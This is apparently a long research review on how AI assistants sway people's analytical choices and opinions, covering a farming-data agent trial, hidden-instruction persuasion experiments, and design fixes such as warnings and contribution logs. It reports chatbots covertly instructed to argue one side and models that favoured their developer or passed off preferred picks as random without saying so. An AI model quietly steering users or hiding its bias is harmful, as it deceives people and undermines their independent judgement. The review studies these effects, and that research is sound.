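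They also had to choose how to compare farms that had joined with farms that hadn't, since those that joined may have been better run all along. One method compares the two groups' yields directly and adjusts for recorded differences such as size and soil. The other, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group's yields changed. Suppose yields went from 105 to 112 on the farms that joined and from 100 to 104 on the others. The farms that joined are now almost 8 percent ahead, and if size and soil explain little of that gap, most of it counts as the service's effect under the first method. But their yields rose by 6.7 percent and the others' by 4 percent, so the estimated effect under difference-in-differences is only 2.7 points. The data can't fully rule out that something unrecorded matters, such as the farmers' skill, which would bias the first method, or that yields on the farms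 that joined would have risen faster anyway, which would bias the second.

Another choice was whether the estimate should cover only the farms that had joined or the full membership. If the service adds 5 percent on the farms that joined but would add only 1 percent on the rest, the average across all members is 2.6 percent. The 2.6 percent figure is partly extrapolation, because no one has seen how the other farms do with the service, though a board considering a rollout might seem to need it.

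Finally, the analysts could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produce more. Suppose nine small farms each increase their output by 5 percent, while one large farm that produces as much as all nine together has no increase. The average increase per farm is 4.5 percent, but total output rises by only 2.5 percent.

Analysts had this kind of freedom long before AI. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) describes a case in which researchers' reported findings aligned with their prior beliefs. In the paper's own experiments, AI agents given different beliefs also tended to select final analyses that fitted those beliefs. In the farming trial, the agent supplied the starting preference, and a human analyst decided whether to adopt it.

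### What the analysts chose

Across the four choices, the analysts went with the agent's side 86 percent of the time.

| Choice | Options | Went with the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Yield per hectare, or yield per operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm equally, or by production | 90% |
| Comparison | Adjusted direct comparison, or difference-in-differences | 82% |
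| Farms covered | Farms that joined, or the full membership | 81% |

The 86 percent figure somewhat overstates the agent's influence. A coin flip set which option the agent favoured, so analysts would have matched it on about 50 percent of the choices even if they had ignored it. Herdagdelen and colleagues also calculated how much more often analysts picked an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, with a margin of error from 60 to 83. If nobody went against the agent out of contrariness, the agent's side determined about 72 percent of the choices. In the other 28 percent, analysts would have chosen the same option whichever one the agent favoured, and they matched the agent by chance in about half of those, which accounts for the rest of the 86 percent.

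In 38 cases, an analyst stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts then switched sides 60 percent of the time if the agent disagreed and 6 percent of the time if it agreed. The comparison is fair because a coin flip decided whether the agent disagreed. The gap is far too large to be due to chance, although 38 cases give only a rough idea of its size. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan before turning to the agent. The agent wrote the code and argued against two of the plan's choices. The analyst answered, "Okay, let use you recomendation." We can't tell from this reply whether the arguments had convinced the analyst or the analyst just wanted to move on.

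On 77 percent of decisions, the agent gave its side before the analyst had stated a view, according to KIberblick. On 39 percent, the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. KIberblick compares this to anchoring, in which the first number mentioned pulls later estimates towards it. The comparison is loose, because the agent gave reasons and an anchor can be just a number.

The agent's opinion on the final recommendation had a weaker effect. Analysts recommended the rollout 54 percent of the time when the agent favoured it and 36 percent when it didn't. The researchers' preregistered calculation put the difference at 17 points. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 7 percent of the time, above the usual 5 percent cut-off. With around 25 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only a big effect, so it can't settle whether there was a modest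 one. The agent's opinion may also have made analysts more willing to recommend a policy that their own estimate didn't support, but that 23-point difference could also be due to chance.

The four analytical choices had already strongly influenced what analysts recommended. Knowing only which sides the agent had taken on them, the researchers could correctly predict 82 percent of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue the service, while always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61 percent of the time. They hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and some analysts seem to have recommended the one-year trial instead, so the improvement probably amounts to about eight people. The result is still plausible, because once an analyst had an estimate, the board's threshold mostly settled the recommendation. A manager who let the agent run the analysis but reserved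 the recommendation for a human would have excluded the agent's opinion only from the step where it mattered least.

### What they said afterwards

After the task, the analysts answered a questionnaire about why they had chosen each option, without being able to see their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any of their answers. None had guessed that someone had assigned the agent its views.

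Unlike people in the choice blindness experiments, who lost track of what they had chosen, these analysts knew their choices and gave reasons that supported them. But they did not say where the reasons had come from.

That omission is weaker evidence of unawareness than some coverage suggests, including a KIberblick report whose title means "Experts follow the agent without noticing". The questionnaire asked for reasons, and people who give a reason don't normally say who first suggested it. A doctor explaining why she prescribed a drug rarely names the colleague who recommended it. Some overlap in arguments is also expected, since each option has a few textbook points in its favour that a trained analyst might have made without the agent, though that can't account for the nearly verbatim passages. And 48 percent did not rate the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Herdagdelen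 and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

Whatever the analysts privately knew, a reader would usually have taken their explanations for independent reasoning. Their confidence didn't show who had followed the agent either. Those who had followed it on all four choices averaged 71 on a scale from 0 (no better than a coin toss) to 100 (staking one's professional reputation), and those who had resisted at least once averaged 73. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

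An older experiment found a similar gap between experts' choices and their explanations. The Transmitter describes how researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated prices. The listed price swayed both groups equally, even though the estate agents had seven to nine years' experience on average. The students admitted that the price had influenced them, while the estate agents mostly denied it and pointed to the neighbourhood, the property's features and their own professional judgement.

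Experts may also take rejected suggestions as proof of their independence, as did one of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed. Requarth (2026), in *Feels like thinking*, reports that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller, asked about a newspaper column he had written with AI, stressed that he had rejected many of its suggestions. The analysts also rejected the agent's side about one time in seven, yet the coin still determined most of their choices.

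### Does more expertise help?

Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's influence, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial. Expertise may still make a difference, because all 50 participants had enough training to pass the test, and a group that small would reveal only a very strong protective effect.

Another study from the same month did find that experts behaved differently. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) had 20 professionals think aloud while using an agent on a data science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to hand in invalid solutions. The experts more often broke the problem into parts and checked the agent's work, even though it meant finishing less.

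The two results are consistent if expertise mainly helps people find mistakes, such as those in an invalid solution. When the agent recommends yield per hectare, a careful analyst can check the definition, the code and the arithmetic, find no mistakes, and still not have considered whether the cooperative would rather know about costs.

### How much weight the trial can bear

Fifty people are enough to establish an effect of 72 points, but too few to settle the smaller ones. Another weakness is that the team registered its plan after the first 17 participants had started. Researchers register a plan in advance so that they can't choose the analysis that makes their results look best, and here early data could in principle have influenced the plan. That is a reason for caution about the borderline results. But the main result comes from counting how often people agreed with a coin toss, and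 it's hard to see how a convenient choice of method could have produced it.

The setting matters more. The data were synthetic and no real farm depended on the outcome, so the analysts had less reason to resist the agent than if they had to face a client again. They also knew little about the cooperative. Someone who had worked there for ten years would know whether its members were short of land or money, and would probably have had a view on how to measure productivity before the agent brought it up. The analysts followed the agent most often on that choice.

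The agent was also unusually insistent. *Everything but the Software* (2026) points out that the researchers deliberately strengthened its preferences and tested one model on one task. Agents do have preferences without such instructions, and KIberblick reports that one left to itself settled on the same five options in 91 percent of runs. But an agent can pick an option consistently without arguing for it as hard as the one in this study did.

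### Isn't it reasonable to follow a good argument?

The analysts have a decent defence. If two options are about equally good, it hardly matters which one they take, and an honest argument from a capable assistant is a better tiebreaker than most. Another half hour on the choice would be a poor use of the client's money. The agent also seems to have earned some trust. Three of the 50 analyses done with it had serious flaws, compared with six of the 11 done without it, and the median time was 65 minutes with it and 90 without. The analysts who worked without the agent had chosen to, so they may have differed in other ways, but the gap is wide.

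This justifies many of the individual choices, but it doesn't explain why the analysts found opposite arguments about equally convincing. If those who heard the case for yield per hectare chose it, and those who heard the case for yield per operating cost chose that, then the case they heard determined their choice. An analyst who knows a choice is close also knows there is a good argument on the other side. According to KIberblick, the agent seldom explained why a competent person might choose differently, and the analysts often didn't ask.

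The analysts' confidence is also hard to reconcile with the defence. If they saw these as close calls and knew they could push the result across the threshold, they should have had doubts about the recommendation. Their average confidence of 71 or 73 out of 100 suggests they had few. They may have been sure of their calculations and forgotten how much depended on the choices behind them.

Some of the choices also weren't really the analyst's or the agent's to make. Whether the cooperative should care more about its harvest or its costs depends on what its members want, and an argument about measurement can't settle that. The natural response would be to report both figures and let the board decide. An analyst who accepts the agent's case and reports only one figure makes the decision for the board, which may never learn that it had a choice.

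The defence also does not carry over from an agent whose choices are set by a coin to one with settled habits. In the trial, two analysts' agents would have taken the same side on all four choices only one time in 16, so a board that hired two analysts would probably have received two different analyses and asked why. Two ordinary agents of the same kind would usually make the same choices, leaving the board no disagreement to ask about.

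## How strong is the influence in everyday use?

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose the topic, paid people to work on it, and made the assistant favor one side. Someone who mostly asks a chatbot about recipes and spreadsheets may go months without seeing an argument about any particular policy. Velez and colleagues tested a slanted chatbot under conditions closer to everyday use, and their field experiment is the best evidence that the influence is small.

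### Eight weeks of quiet argument

The researchers built a chatbot platform with the usual features, running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. For one group of 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. It was told to do so in a sentence or two, and only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The chatbots used by the other two groups had no such instruction, but after eight weeks, people in one of those groups each had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

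The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (margin of error 0 to 0.07), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month, the eight weeks would shift the vote by about 1 percentage point and the single conversation by about 21.

*AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. The experiment by Velez and colleagues supports this. They chose basic income partly because it fits into conversations about jobs and money, yet after five weeks only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The researchers then put an economics story in everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page, and the share rose to 60 percent by the end.

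Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap, though. If the instruction affected only the 60 percent who encountered the topic, its average effect on them was about 0.06 (0.034 divided by 0.6). The researchers' estimate, which counts only people to whom the chatbot argued its assigned side, is 0.068. If exposure explained the whole gap, exposed people should have moved by about 0.36, and the group as a whole by about 0.2.

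The quiet arguments were also much shorter, with a typical 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open one. Their effect may have worn off quickly too. It was 0.10 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for the topic in the day before the final survey, and 0.06 among those with an opening in the last week. People weren't randomly assigned to have recent openings, so this is only weak evidence. Repetition didn't clearly increase the effect. The third of participants whose earlier conversations suggested the most openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third, but their views didn't shift more.

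People in the quiet-argument group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were slightly less willing to recommend it. In the co-writing experiments, most people called one-sided suggestions balanced. A slanted sentence looks like help to someone writing an essay about basic income, but a remark on that subject interrupts someone working on a household budget. The participants also knew they were in a study and might come across persuasive information.

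### When the user brings the topic

Co-writing mostly removes the exposure problem, because the resident raises the street closure herself and every suggestion is about it. In a social media pilot on the same platform, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss the subject, so the pilot is a better guide to a single writing session than the main experiment. It used the same models and largely the same people, but its immediate effect of 0.17 standard deviations was about five times as large as the main experiment's.

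The changes behind that average varied by question. People's agreement that heavy social media use harms young people's mental health fell by almost 0.2 standard deviations, as did their agreement that scientists consider social media harmful. Their views on whether social media does more good than harm overall moved by only 0.07. Someone who already has an overall opinion can apparently accept a few new claims without changing it much. The resident hadn't formed an opinion yet, so new claims about the shops could influence hers more.

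How much this influence matters for the public depends on how often people write or talk about an issue with a model. On the platform, 0.3 percent of conversations were about immigration and 0.04 percent about abortion. At those rates, someone who has ten conversations a week would have one or two about immigration a year and one about abortion every five years. According to *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, politics made up about half a percent of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, about as much as home furnishing. Nearly half of the political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3 percent ended in advice or a recommendation.

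The share depends heavily on the definition. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that 5.75 percent of conversations in late September touched on politics, public policy or social issues. Counts of chatbot conversations also leave out people who write in an email program with inline suggestions, a setting closer to what the co-writing experiments studied.

For any one issue, then, the effect on average public opinion is probably tiny, even if each writing session has the effect the experiments found. This is less reassuring when the people who write have more influence than the rest of the public. If 100 people in a town of 10,000 write to the council with an assistant that shifts each writer's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, average opinion in the town moves by 0.002 standard deviations, too little for a survey to detect. But the council reads the letters, and these may shift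 more than the writers' opinions do, as the text did in the social media writing experiment.

### How long the shifts last

No study seems to have followed up with people weeks after they wrote with inline suggestions, so the evidence on persistence comes mainly from conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems argue for British policy positions in text chats that typically took 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, 2,782 people who had talked to an AI, a human persuader or a neutral chatbot rated their views again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points on a 100-point scale to 1.9. The social media pilot's effect, 0.10 standard deviations after three weeks, had also nearly disappeared after nine. Shifts of this kind seem to mostly fade, though the small effect that remained in the longer study was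 still distinguishable from zero.

A smaller experiment found that the influence did not fade. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to change some of the ratings. Acts that averaged 7.5 out of 9 beforehand averaged 7.0 straight after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Chance could explain the further drop, though the paper describes the effect as growing.

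The design also makes the chatbot's influence hard to separate from ordinary drift. The chatbot argued high ratings down and low ratings up, but extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle anyway when people rate again. In the comparison condition, people talked about other acts with a neutral chatbot. Ratings of those acts stayed stable, but they already averaged close to the middle, where upward and downward drift would cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. The evidence would have been more convincing if the chatbot had pushed some ratings away from the middle.

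The closest evidence on writing comes from *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (2025), in which people wrote either for their own side of an issue or for the opposite one. At a later follow-up, 46 percent of those who had written for the other side had moved towards it or towards moderation, compared with about 14 percent of those who had written for their own. The groups were too small to establish that this difference was real, but it fits the older research on self-persuasion that Greenwald described. If that research applies to co-writing, shifts from writing could last longer than shifts from conversation.

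A shift in opinion also only has to last until the decision is made. If the council votes next week, it matters little that the resident would have become indifferent again by the summer.

### Do models lean without instructions?

The IssueBench tests showed that ordinary models favour a side on many political issues even without hidden instructions. Newer work has found biases on more everyday questions. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) tested for them by changing a detail that shouldn't affect the answer. In one test, a user is considering a less interesting job at another company and asks for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude's answers changed depending on which company was named, in a way that favoured its own developer, Anthropic. Most of the models tested never mentioned a bias.

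In another test, the user asked the model to break a tie between two leisure activities by picking one at random. The GPT and Gemini models, and some Claude models, more often picked activities that they had rated highly when asked directly. They mostly presented the choice as random, so a user would have no reason to think it reflected the model's opinion.

These biases are inconsistent. The GPT models showed no bias towards OpenAI in the questions about AI companies, and the Gemini model leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues note that many of the biases were small and that some of the tasks were artificial. Some of the results could also have explanations other than bias. For example, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI bubble would pop when the user mentioned investing in Anthropic rather than OpenAI. Its answers could differ without favouring either company if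 it treated the question as partly about the prospects of the company mentioned.

Agents that analyse data also have habits. The one in the farming trial nearly always picked the same options when it had no assigned side. Repeated analyses aren't always that uniform. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) gave 150 agents the same stock exchange data and found that their estimates varied roughly as much as those of human researchers. A single choice accounted for up to 95 percent of the differences on a given question. The two models behind the agents differed systematically on all six questions, and some options that human researchers had proposed never came up.

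In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026), agents often reached opposite conclusions about the same hypothesis. That study deliberately varied the model and the framing of the prompt, so its results varied more than one person using one assistant should expect. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and ran two agents 20 times each on a question about immigration and support for social policy. The agents' estimates mostly stayed close to those of human teams, although one agent, OpenAI's Codex, used the same basic type of regression in 95 percent of its runs.

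An agent can therefore be unpredictable about one choice and rigid about another, and a user who sees only one run can't tell which is which. A careful reader might also miss a bias in the finished report. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, agents tended to produce analyses that fit the beliefs they had been given, yet 78 percent of the reports passed review by a majority of human experts.

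On most topics, an ordinary assistant probably leans less than the ones in the experiments, and it probably affects opinion less. But its leans can affect many more topics than the one or two an experimenter picks.

### What real conversations can show

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million real conversations with Claude. They looked for signs that a conversation could lead the user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their own values. The most common severe problem, the potential for false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

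Some users asked the AI to write romantic messages word for word and apparently sent them unchanged. A few later regretted sending messages the AI had drafted and recognized that the words weren't their own, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues give an example of what they were looking for: someone who values a forest but is short of time asks an AI to draft a public comment, which then fails to reflect their position. The resident's letter could be a milder case, but a rater who saw only her conversation would find a polite request, a sensible argument and a satisfied user, with no record of what she would have concluded alone. The low rate is good evidence that dramatic cases are rare, but it doesn't help much in estimating how common subtle shifts are. In conversations on which users had left feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024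 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave feedback may also have changed.

Larger samples of conversations won't show whether people think differently a month after using AI. *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), an independent study by a Stanford group, covers 249,834 conversations with Claude. The researchers couldn't read them, so a model labelled them instead. In an early check on public conversations, the model's labels matched human ones only 56 percent of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) explains that each study of this kind draws its own random sample and doesn't follow users over time, so researchers can see only what people asked for on one occasion.

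No study seems to have measured whether an opinion changed by inline suggestions lasts until the next day, or how months of writing with suggestions that lean the same way would affect opinions. Nor has anyone measured how far an unmodified assistant shifts the opinions of people writing about a topic they chose themselves.

A platform like the one Velez and colleagues built, with random assignment and weekly surveys, could answer all of these questions if people used it for their own letters and essays. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks after the experiment to see how long its effects lasted. They dropped it because the quiet arguments had such a small effect, so it is also unknown how much of the 0.36 shift from the open conversation remained.

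## What helps people keep their conclusions their own?

Helping the resident keep her conclusion her own could mean two things. One is raising felt ownership, so that she feels that her letter is hers. The other is weakening the effect of the assistant's lean, so that she would reach much the same conclusion whether it favoured or opposed the closure. Designers of writing tools have mostly worked on felt ownership, but raising it may not weaken the effect of the lean.

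### Designs that raise felt ownership

Most of these designs make people do more of the work. Joshi and Vogel had found that people feel more ownership of AI-written stories when they write longer prompts, so they tested two ways to encourage longer prompts. In one, anyone whose prompt was under 150 words had to hold down the submit button, for up to a minute if they had written almost nothing. In the other, they had to move a slider up and down as many as 225 times. Each of 29 participants wrote one prompt with an ordinary button and then one with each technique. With the ordinary button, the median prompt was 15 words and median ownership was about 28 out of 100. These rose to 35 words and 41 with the held button, and to 49 words and 47.5 with the slider.

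Longer prompts don't seem to explain all of that rise. Ownership correlated only weakly with prompt length (0.28) and more strongly with how mentally demanding people found the task (0.5). One participant said the slider made them feel a slightly deeper connection to the story "since I sort of had to work for it", although moving a slider adds nothing to a story. Everyone also used the ordinary button first, so some of the rise may have come from practice. In a second experiment, the software showed AI-written questions about what else the prompt could include. Prompts grew to about 150 words with both techniques, but people felt no more ownership than without the questions.

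Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six obstacles of this kind. Each of 24 people wrote eight answers of 50 to 80 words on subjects such as nuclear power, one with each obstacle, one with an ordinary chatbot and one alone. They rated their ownership of each answer from 1 to 5, and answers written with the ordinary chatbot averaged 2.

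| Version | What the person had to do | Rise in ownership over the ordinary chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | Write alone | 2.71 |
| Elenchus | Work from a chatbot that only asked challenging questions | 2.25 |
| Think Multiplier | Write at least 20 words to get a reply about half as long | 1.92 |
| Less is More | Work with replies of one sentence | 1.38 |
| Timer Lockout | Slide a timer to see the reply for 15 seconds | 1.21 |
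| User Echo | Draft an answer before seeing the chatbot's | 1.04 |
| Hold Reveal | Hold down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 |

Holding down four keys raised people's sense of ownership about as much as drafting their own answer first. The study was small and asked only one question about ownership, so minor differences between the obstacles mean little. With each of the six obstacles, people were slower on average than they were without any chatbot. Some people got around the obstacles, for example by padding a prompt with strings of repeated letters.

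People also feel more ownership, and take less text from the model, when AI feedback is attached to particular passages. In *AnchoredAI* (Lou, Crowley and colleagues, 2025), 22 students revised other people's essays with AI feedback that appeared either in a chat window or as comments in the document. When they worked on grammar and style, they pasted an average of 199 words at a time with the chat and 35 with the comments. They changed 22.5 percent of the essay with the chat and 6.8 percent with the comments. The comments took more mental effort, but students felt more in control and agreed more strongly that they were the main contributor. One said they had to ask themselves, "Do I actually want this change in there?" The AI still decided which passages needed a comment.

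Style matching is different because it requires almost no extra effort. Zhang and colleagues had a model describe five features of a person's earlier writing, such as its tone and formality, and then told the assistant to imitate them. This raised people's sense of ownership by 0.43 points on the 7-point scale across a project proposal and a cover letter. Presenting the assistant as a writing coach called Emma didn't prevent the usual drop in ownership.

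### Does more ownership mean less influence?

A design that makes text feel more like one's own may hide the AI's influence without reducing it. Style matching is the clearest example, because an assistant can copy the resident's phrasing perfectly and still supply only arguments for the closure. In Zhang's experiment, people given style-matched suggestions felt more ownership even though they took more of their text from the AI. Matching could also remove the differences in style that help people work out later what the AI contributed. Zhang and colleagues propose a button that would rephrase an accepted suggestion in the writer's own voice, which would remove the most obvious sign that the idea came from the AI.

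This is a reason for concern, but it isn't proof. None of these four studies measured whether anyone's opinion changed, and a cover letter has no contested conclusion. People may also take more text from the AI without being more influenced by it. Matching might even reduce one kind of distortion. Some of the unmatched suggestions in Zhang's study sounded more confident than the text around them, whereas an assistant that imitated a hesitant writer might keep her "perhaps".

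Requiring more effort from users could help or hurt. If the resident has to write a long prompt or answer a series of questions, she will contribute more of her own material and leave the assistant less to fill in. But if people persuade themselves by finding reasons for a suggested claim, making her work harder on the claim about the shops could convince her more thoroughly.

An experiment could test whether matching an assistant's suggestions to a writer's style increases the writer's sense of ownership without weakening the assistant's influence. People would write about a street closure with an assistant that leans for or against it, and half of each group would get suggestions matched to their style. Matching would have this effect if it increased the sense of ownership but left the two groups' opinions as far apart as they were without it. Asking people a week later who had thought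 of each argument would show whether matching also made the influence harder to trace.

### Warnings that work in conversation

Warnings can directly weaken the effect of a chatbot's lean when it argues with someone openly. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss political questions with a chatbot instructed to change their views. Some first read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, may emphasise one side of an issue, and can be prompted to persuade or manipulate. In the second of the two experiments, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

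Overall, the warnings reduced the change in people's views by about 48 percent without noticeably lowering trust in AI in general. Knowing the chatbot's side gave no clear extra protection. The 48 percent figure is an average of percentage reductions, and the effect looks smaller in points. On a 100-point scale, people without a warning moved about 8 points towards the chatbot's side, and the warnings reduced that shift by about 2 points. This comparison is rough because the two averages may weight the experiments differently, but it suggests that 48 percent may overstate the effect.

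A warning that helps people resist an AI's influence can also make them less open to good arguments. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. A chatbot instructed to be truthful then argued for the economists' view. Telling people that the chatbot was biased against their own party reduced its persuasive effect by 23 percent, or by 28 percent when the message included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the other side. A warning about bias in no particular direction had a significantly smaller effect. People given the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, and kept more of their misconceptions.

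Warnings may have failed in the co-writing experiments partly because the writers had little occasion to argue back. In a conversation, a person replies after the chatbot makes its case, so someone who has read a warning has an obvious opportunity to object. An inline suggestion appears while the writer is looking for the next sentence, and the task doesn't call for a rebuttal. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), Naaman said that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded", and even someone watching for persuasion may not recognise it in a suggestion half a sentence long.

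Sample size could also partly explain the different results. The co-writing experiment that included warnings divided 1,097 people among at least four groups, so the groups could have been too small to show the effect of a warning that halved an already small shift. Nobody seems to have tried Orchinik and Rand's paragraph with people writing with inline suggestions.

### Forming a view first

Thinking about a question alone before bringing in an AI seems sensible. Vicente and Matute (2023) tested a version of this with a simple visual task in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. People diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue samples showed more dark or light cells. A simulated AI labelled each picture. It was right about most but always wrong when 40 percent of the cells were dark and 60 percent light. People working alone misjudged only about 6 percent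 of those pictures.

In one experiment, people who had the AI's labels misjudged 35 percent of the pictures it got wrong. After the researchers switched the AI off, they still misjudged 18 percent, compared with 5 percent among people who never had its labels. They also tended to extend its mistake to pictures with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which the AI had never labelled.

In a further experiment, 197 people did the task both with and without the AI, in different orders. Those who started with the AI misjudged 37 percent of the critical pictures, and 33 percent after it was removed. Those who started alone misjudged 7 percent, and then 37 percent once they had the AI. Practising alone first gave them no visible protection, even though about four in five participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

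Counting cells is very different from forming an opinion. The people counting cells had also practised on different pictures, so they had not yet judged the one in front of them when the AI labelled it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports an experiment in which participants first decided whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer for the same faces. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed and almost never when it agreed.

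The evidence from more complicated tasks is similar. Analysts in the farming trial often gave up a stated preference when the agent disagreed, and participants in the second co-writing attitude experiment moved away from opinions they had recorded weeks earlier. Committing to a view first clearly doesn't stop the AI's influence, but it might weaken it somewhat. Neither study tested this, because neither randomly assigned some people to commit first and others not to.

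Drafting first also matters less if the AI takes over afterwards. At the end of the session, Chen and Gero tested people's memory of their answers. Drafting an answer before seeing the chatbot's was the only one of the six obstacles that didn't clearly improve recall over the ordinary chatbot, probably because people still received a finished text they could use.

Writing down a view first is probably more useful for noticing a change than for preventing one. Someone who misremembers a new opinion as an old one can check a dated note. The resident might write that the noise keeps her awake, that she hasn't decided about the closure, and that she knows nothing about the shops. If she is demanding the closure an hour later, she can see that what she learned about the shops changed her mind, and she can ask a shopkeeper about it. She may find that she was right to change her mind.

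### Asking for the case against

If the analysts in the farming trial had heard a good case for both options, the agent's preference would probably have mattered less. The same should be true of an assistant that helps with a letter, but no study seems to have tested whether asking for the opposing case reduces the influence of the assistant's preference.

The closest evidence comes from Chen and Gero's experiment, in which one chatbot asked questions that challenged people's premises and wrote none of the answer. People later recalled about 78 percent of what they had written with it, compared with 38 percent with an ordinary chatbot and 88 percent when writing alone. That suggests they had thought about the content, but it isn't evidence that their conclusions depended less on the chatbot. Its questions can still influence what people conclude, because it chooses what to ask about.

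People may also not want opposition when it would help them most. One of Chen and Gero's participants had already decided what to argue and found the questions frustrating, because they wanted "information or things to back up my thoughts".

The opposing case has to be good. A model biased towards the closure might produce a weak case against it, and dismissing that case could make the resident more confident. Models' answers also tend to match what the user seems to believe, so it would make sense for her to start a new conversation without saying which side she is on. She could ask for the best case for keeping the street open to cars, then start another conversation and ask for the best case for closing it. If each case convinces her as she reads it, she has learned that the arguments alone won't decide the matter and that she needs facts about her street.

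### Recording who contributed what

Writing software already has much of the information needed to record what the writer and the AI each contributed. In Zhang's editor, an accepted suggestion looks the same as the rest of the draft, but the software logs it. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the log to keep accepted passages faintly highlighted or to display a running percentage of AI text, but they haven't tested either idea.

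A record like this would help with a problem that people can't solve by thinking harder. Zindulka's experiment showed that people often confidently claim an AI's idea as their own once they have written it up themselves. But a log of accepted words would miss these cases. It would show most of the resident's paragraph about the shops as her own, because she reworded the suggestion and added an example. The people in the testing experiment who accepted no suggestions would have scored zero percent AI, yet their opinions shifted too, so a low score could give people false reassurance.

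Recording reasons would be more useful than recording words. The resident could note who first raised each main reason in her letter and whether she has checked it. She wouldn't have to rely on memory if the software kept every suggestion it had shown her, including the ones she ignored. The researchers in the farming trial used such a record to trace the analysts' arguments back to the agent.

The resident would write a short record noting that the noise was her own reason, which she knows about because she hears it every night, and that the point about the shops came from the assistant and she hasn't checked it. If she later has reason to distrust the assistant, she will know to look at the point about the shops again.

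## When is a conclusion reached with AI rightly called one's own?

The resident's record shows that the argument about the shops came from her assistant, but it doesn't settle whether the conclusion she built on it is her own. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question in terms of autonomy, or self-government. Many of them wrote about desires rather than opinions, but their accounts apply fairly easily here because her letter expresses both. She believes the closure would help the shops, and she wants the council to go ahead.

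### Standing behind a view

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, Harry Frankfurt (1971) compared two drug addicts who always give in to their cravings. One hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to abstain, while the other doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. Frankfurt called what the unwilling addict has a second-order volition, a desire about which of one's desires should lead to action. By forming it, the unwilling addict makes the desire to abstain "more truly his own" and can meaningfully describe the craving as a force other than his own.

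On this account, the resident's demand for the closure is hers if she identifies with it, wherever the argument came from. She doesn't have to think hard about it, since Frankfurt allowed that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without seriously considering what is at stake.

One objection is that someone could also ask whether she endorses her endorsement, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a decisive commitment ends the series, because the person has decided there is nothing further to ask. The philosopher Gary Watson called this arbitrary. Peeters reports in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later conceded his notion of commitment was "terribly obscure".

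A more damaging objection is that the influence can also produce the endorsement. *Carving a Life from Legacy* (Cyr, 2018) retells a thought experiment by Alfred Mele about Beth, an exceptionally kind woman. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of a cruel man. She wakes up wanting to kill a neighbour, finds on reflection that this desire fits her new values perfectly, and does it. She meets Frankfurt's conditions, yet many people think she didn't act freely.

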